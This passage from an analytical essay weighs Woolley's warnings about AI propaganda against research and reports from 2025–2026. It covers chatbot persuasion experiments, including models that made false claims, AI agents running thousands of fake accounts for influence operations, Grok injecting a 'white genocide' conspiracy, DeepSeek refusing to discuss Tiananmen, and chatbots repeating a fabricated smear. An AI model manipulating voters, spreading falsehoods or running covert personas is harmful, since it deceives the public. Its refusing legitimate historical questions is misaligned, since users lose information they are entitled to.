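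The sceptics' caveats lend Woolley the most support on minority communities. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis of demand may apply best to close, polarised races in which the parties have already reached everyone. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. Communities with little reliable political news in their own language meet that condition.

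A third argument is that mass persuasion has small effects. Simon and Altay cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and then ran nine more. In both sets, advertising and personal contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. These results are strong evidence against predictions that AI would swing elections, but Woolley had not made that prediction and had called votes the wrong thing to measure.

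Two other findings in the same review do bear on what Woolley said in 2024. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made no statistically detectable difference. This concerns the central claim of his warning, although they tested single messages and not conversations. The other finding concerns repetition, which Woolley had told KXAN makes an idea stick whether or not people believe it. When researchers repeated Donald Trump's false statements to Americans, belief in them rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Repetition may well make a claim memorable, but it can also make some people less likely to believe it.

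Finally, the sceptics see the alarm about AI as the latest in a series. Simon and Altay call this a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a phrase from the psychologist Amy Orben. They note that technology companies profit from claims about the power of their products and that researchers who make bold claims get more attention. Kapoor and Narayanan find similar fears in the reaction to language models released in 2019 and 2023, and in a 1912 American bill that would have criminalised editing photographs without the subject's consent. Woolley is part of this history, since he had expected computational propaganda to be worse in 2020 than in 2016. A run of false alarms is a reason to demand better evidence for the next one, but it doesn't show what a new tool can do.

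Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections but not subtler ones. Others are more worried by the same evidence. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, a group that supports elections around the world, warns against treating early data as a reason to be less vigilant, and the Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* predicts greater effects in future.

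### What Woolley conceded in October 2025

Woolley accepted much of the sceptics' case in an essay with Dean Jackson for the Journal of Democracy, *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), which also appeared in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026). They write that events had proved the sceptics right that producing content quickly and cheaply would not help propagandists much. Adding more content makes little difference on an internet that is already saturated, and nobody needs advanced technology to persuade people of what they already believe. They add that people seem to be projecting older fears about social media onto generative AI, often wrongly or without evidence.

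Jackson had been moving toward this view for some time. In October 2024, Jackson and Conroy described the risks to elections as "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack". That same month, Woolley was still reporting growing use of AI in disinformation campaigns. The essay doesn't mention this or any of his other earlier statements, so readers have to work out which ones he had given up.

The concession clearly applies to the warning about volume. It also weakens the claim about AI's "central role" in disinformation operations, since that claim is hard to reconcile with the view that cheap content helped propagandists little. It does not address mimicry. The essay neither repeats nor withdraws what Woolley had called a key finding a year earlier, and it does not discuss propaganda in minority languages.

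Jackson and Woolley keep the claim about campaign targeting, but in a milder form. They see a slow but steady change in how campaigns create and spread messages behind the scenes, as campaigners test AI for data analysis and targeted messaging. In the coming years, this could let campaigns pick out groups such as undecided voters more precisely. Jackson and Woolley offer no new evidence for the claim, citing Jackson and Conroy's article and the 2024 interviews with consultants. Simon and Altay give reasons to expect slow change. Campaigns around the world still spend most of their targeted advertising money on audiences chosen by a single criterion, such as gender, and strategists often overrule their models on a hunch.

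The biggest change is that Jackson and Woolley now place the serious dangers years or decades away. They said in The Guardian on 9 October, the day they recorded a podcast for Review of Democracy's *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?* (2025), that they were worried about 2050, not 2026. This position is easier to defend than a forecast for the next election, but much harder to test.

### Three longer-term risks

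The new warning is more about institutions than propaganda. Jackson and Woolley fear, first, that AI will come between politicians and the public and break the feedback that representative government depends on. One of their examples is the AI caller used by Shamaine Daniels, who was running for Congress (Schneier on Security, *AI and the Future of American Politics*, 2025). The caller's maker imagined that state and local officials might one day use such callers to collect and analyse voters' opinions. Pollsters may also make up for falling response rates by asking AI what hypothetical voters would say.

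Jackson and Woolley object that collecting opinions is not the same as deliberation, in which people question each other's assumptions and sometimes change their minds. They cite experiments in which 500 American voters met to discuss divisive issues and came away with closer views and less hostility to the other party. They argue that a politician who works from data alone has less reason to compromise and more reason to send divisive messages to selected groups, but they offer no direct evidence that legislators behave this way. A politician could also learn more from an AI caller's open questions than from a two-question poll, provided someone reads the answers.

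Their most concrete case is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third from a single computer science student. The case shows that officials could lose track of what the public thought even five years before ChatGPT. Generative AI would make such fraud harder to spot, because every fake comment could have its own wording.

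The second risk is that AI will concentrate wealth and power, "preserving only the façade of democracy", in the words of the essay's English abstract. The argument starts from research that finds economic inequality to be a strong predictor of democratic decline, even in old democracies. According to the essay, wealthy elites have accepted workers' demands for redistribution partly because they needed an educated workforce, and unions increased workers' bargaining power. If owners of capital believe that software can replace those workers, they have less reason to accept such demands. Greater inequality then weakens democracy, which in turn does less to limit inequality.

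This is a serious argument, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Jackson and Woolley call AI a "normal technology", a term they take from Narayanan and Kapoor, and describe its usefulness as uncertain. Yet the second risk is greatest if AI can do the work of a large part of the labour force. As evidence that it might, they cite a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could replace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But the essay also asks policymakers to rely less on the views of people in the industry.

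The third risk, to news and information, already has the most evidence behind it. Chatbots and AI summaries answer questions using material that publishers paid to produce, so readers have less reason to visit the publishers' sites. The education company Chegg has sued Google on these grounds. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for training on its articles and may win a settlement that pays for access, but local papers lack the money and influence to do the same. Jackson and Woolley repeat media researcher Courtney Radsch's point that AI will not go out and interview witnesses. If local reporters lose their jobs, there may be nobody left to conduct those interviews.

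The companies that own the chatbots would gain influence. A social media platform chooses among posts written mostly by its users, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. Jackson and Woolley give two examples of how this could serve political ends. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, brought up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

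The sceptics partly agree about this risk. Simon and Altay write that there is no empirical evidence yet that chatbots crowd out authoritative news, but that it could be a problem for democratic life if they did. Use was still modest in 2025, when 7 percent of people surveyed in 46 markets said they used generative AI to get news. This risk is also the easiest of the three to check before 2050, since publishers can measure their traffic and revenue every year.

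The remedies have changed along with the risks. In 2024, Woolley's proposals dealt mainly with campaign messages and fact-checking. Jackson and Woolley now propose that governments adopt AI more slowly, as Pennsylvania did with a pilot programme for state employees, and audit the systems they buy for risks to human rights. They also suggest tax and labour policies to reduce inequality, and public or charitable support for journalism. They think governments have plenty of ideas but lack the will to use them, because politicians are either dazzled by AI's economic promise or afraid that a rival country will get ahead. None of these measures would limit how campaigns use voters' data, although campaign targeting is the part of the original warning that Woolley still stands by.

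## Tests of AI persuasion and AI-run influence campaigns, 2025 and 2026

Two months after Jackson and Woolley's essay appeared, Nature and Science published experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's political opinions. The experiments measured how recipients responded, which the 2024 interviews did not. Other work from 2025 and 2026 estimates what AI persuasion costs and documents campaigns that use it. Readers can use this research to check three parts of Woolley's 2024 warning separately: that AI can change minds, especially with tailored messages; that it makes manipulation cheaper; and that political operators already use it.

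### Persuasion in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

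Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. This supports Woolley's concern about software that can answer a voter's reply, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

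*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the Nature study by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points, according to a news report republished on Brewminate.

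These are changes in ratings, not votes. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. But Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point, so the chatbots could matter in a close race even if only a small fraction of their effect on ratings carried over to votes.

Both studies found that chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying information, some of it false. In the Science study, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to rely on facts. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because another model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers instructed it to make things up.

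Newer chatbots are more persuasive than older ones. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people and found chatbots more persuasive than the advertisements. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The study also casts doubt on the explanation that chatbots persuade people by giving them facts, because telling OpenAI's GPT-5 to use facts made it much less persuasive.

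Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give an average of almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

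When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign using such conversations would therefore have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

### What tailoring adds

The results are much less favourable to Woolley's 2024 warning about tailored messages. Hackenburg and Tappin's team tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They gave the model a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, compared with a typical effect of 9.4 points in the study, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues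 likewise found no clear gain from microtargeted messages.

This is strong evidence that adapting an argument to personal data does not make it much more persuasive. It is less informative about microtargeting as a way to choose whom to contact, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random. A campaign that uses data to find undecided voters may still save money, even if it sends them all the same message.

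Woolley's "key finding" of October 2024 was about mimicry, or who the sender appears to be. Chen and colleagues partly tested this in 2025. In one experiment, the chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and this made no difference to how far it shifted their views, either immediately or five weeks later. But seeming human is not the same as seeming to belong to someone's community, and a 2026 trial, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that a speaker's apparent loyalties do matter. None of these experiments had a chatbot pose as a fellow Cuban American or a neighbour, so Woolley's claim remains untested.

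In the contest with the debaters, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, participants rated it as more humanlike, but it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI account that pretends to be a person has to stay within those limits, so it loses the main source of AI's advantage. It would still be highly persuasive, since the coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people.

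### From the laboratory to an election

Felix Simon, co-author of *Don't Panic (Yet)*, accepts that chatbots persuade people, but argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that they will not swing elections in the near future. Researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, whereas voters have other things to do and already distrust political messages. Simon expects people to dismiss chatbots that disagree with them, as they already dismiss politicians and news media they dislike. He is more concerned that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will reduce trust in all of them, even if nobody uses it to manipulate a vote.

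His strongest point is about attention, and the experimenters agree. In the Science study, they call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck, because the long, dense conversations that work best are also the hardest to get people to have. The claim that people will dismiss hostile chatbots is weaker. Among participants who began the 2026 contest opposed to the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it. But they had agreed to take part, and such a figure leaves out people who close the chat window after one message.

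### The cost of a persuaded voter

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried to find out what it would cost to get people into these conversations. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, some of which offered $1 to anyone who talked to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. The table shows how the researchers extrapolated from that small trial to a national estimate.

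| Step | Figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the offer | 130 million, about half of American adults | Meta can show it to that many people |
| People who hold a conversation | About 1.15 million | They respond at the same rate as in the trial |
| Share who change their minds | 5 in 100 | They are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, and the effect lasts until the election |
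| Votes gained | About 57,000 | Everyone who changes their mind on one policy also changes their vote |

That is one vote for about every 2,300 people who see the offer. Those votes could decide a very close race if the voters lived in the right place, but every assumption in the table favors a larger effect. The estimate also leaves out rival campaigns, which could run their own chatbots.

Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. The lower figure comes from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, where a conversation cost $2.39. If one conversation in 20 produces a vote, each vote costs about $48. Showing someone a video advertisement cost about five cents, but the researchers assumed it would win one vote per 2,000 viewings.

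The comparison by Chen and colleagues depends on assuming that chatbots would be just as effective in real life as in a survey, while advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements. The median was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote. Advertising is the cheaper method if it keeps more than about 2 percent of its survey effect. The researchers acknowledge this difference in treatment, and their figures do not establish that AI is a cheaper way to win votes.

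The AI cost about five cents per conversation, and almost all the rest of the money went on finding people to talk to. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contest earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for ten minutes, so Woolley was right that AI makes the conversation cheap. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that distribution is the real obstacle also holds, at least for a campaign that has to buy its audience. Nobody has published a similar cost estimate for covert accounts that join existing conversations, where an operator pays for accounts instead of advertisements.

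The technology is also becoming easier to access. Hackenburg and Tappin's team took a free model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. The combined system was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o released in 2024. This fits Woolley's older argument about the democratisation of propaganda, since small groups could run such a system without a large company's permission.

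### AI inside working campaigns

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied it in *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 PNAS Nexus article that shares only its main title with the deepfake study discussed earlier. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from elsewhere. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories with a political slant, and sometimes published the model's notes about its instructions by mistake.

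The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

The operators therefore produced more material without making it worse. They may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The study also did not measure whether more people read the site. Its results are compatible with what Jackson and Woolley conceded about cheap content in October 2025.

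In September 2026, The New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The groups built the agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. American officials told the Times that these campaigns were among the first in which such agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

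One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the country's elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that it ran influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful. Sellek has a reason to play down the results, but the failure of nine accounts in ten suggests that getting and keeping accounts remains difficult, even for a firm with capable software.

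Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, described AI personas that build psychological profiles of their targets and adapt messages as they go, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. Woolley had warned about something very similar. But he also called this kind of source, a company's description of its own product, "wishful marketing", and the documents don't show that the system worked as described.

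### Do the reports of AI agents conflict with the research?

A month after the Times investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two accounts mostly describe different things, although they seem to contradict each other.

Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as many agents that keep lasting identities or roles, coordinate with one another, divide up the work and adapt to what happens. They exclude people who use AI to write posts, and networks of fake personas that an operator manages centrally. Much of the known activity falls into those excluded categories. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns,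 a case of AI assisting human planners.

The agents in the Times investigation come closer to a swarm, since they opened accounts and coordinated messages. The published summary does not show that they divided tasks among themselves or changed tactics in response to people's reactions. IntelEye's operation was also small and, by its own account, ineffective. The September reports are good evidence that software now does work people used to do, but weaker evidence of a self-directing campaign.

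Some disagreement remains, because officials said agents had handled "every stage", and "fully autonomous" is a matter of degree. Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people providing local knowledge, credibility and judgement, and AI providing volume, translation and variety. Such teams would resemble the "semi-organic" campaigns Woolley described in 2022. His maxim that there is always a person behind a bot still applies, although that person may now choose a goal and leave the individual posts to the software.

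### Getting a story discussed

The persuasion experiments all tested whether people changed their minds. Woolley's older account of manufacturing consensus was about getting an idea talked about, which a 2026 study of the Russian campaign Storm-1516 measured. Two of its authors, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, explained the study to Woolley's co-author Dean Jackson in the podcast *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

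The campaign invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. It placed them online and used social media influencers to pass them to communities likely to believe them. Real users then repeated them without knowing where they came from. The researchers followed 11 of these stories on X by counting posts that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a telltale word such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Hardly anyone had used these words about him before, so the researchers could measure each story's share of the conversation. On average, a story made up about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

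This evidence supports Woolley's account better than anything he offered in 2023. Linvill and Warren call the process narrative laundering, and its steps closely resemble the information laundering that Woolley described in Massachusetts. The evidence also includes a measure of size, which his examples lacked. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. Members of the US Congress repeated the yacht story, which DC Weekly had helped to spread.

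The figure is limited because the researchers chose well-documented stories, which are probably more successful than the ones nobody noticed, and because a keyword count includes people who mock or debunk a story. Most importantly, the study does not isolate the effect of AI, and influencers accounted for much of the stories' spread. The study supports Woolley's account of how propaganda can succeed without persuading, but it does not show that generative AI makes this kind of propaganda more effective.

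A case from the American midterm elections comes closer to that claim. Jessica Brandt describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

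The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. There was still little reliable reporting on the accusation, so the chatbots had few corrections to draw on. Brandt thinks the group may have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots.

The chatbots repeated the claim, as reporters and politicians do in Woolley's account of information laundering. Brandt concludes that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as to make it, which weakens the sceptics' argument that AI does not solve the problem of distribution. But a chatbot gives such an answer only to someone who asks, and NewsGuard's test did not measure how many voters asked or believed what they read.
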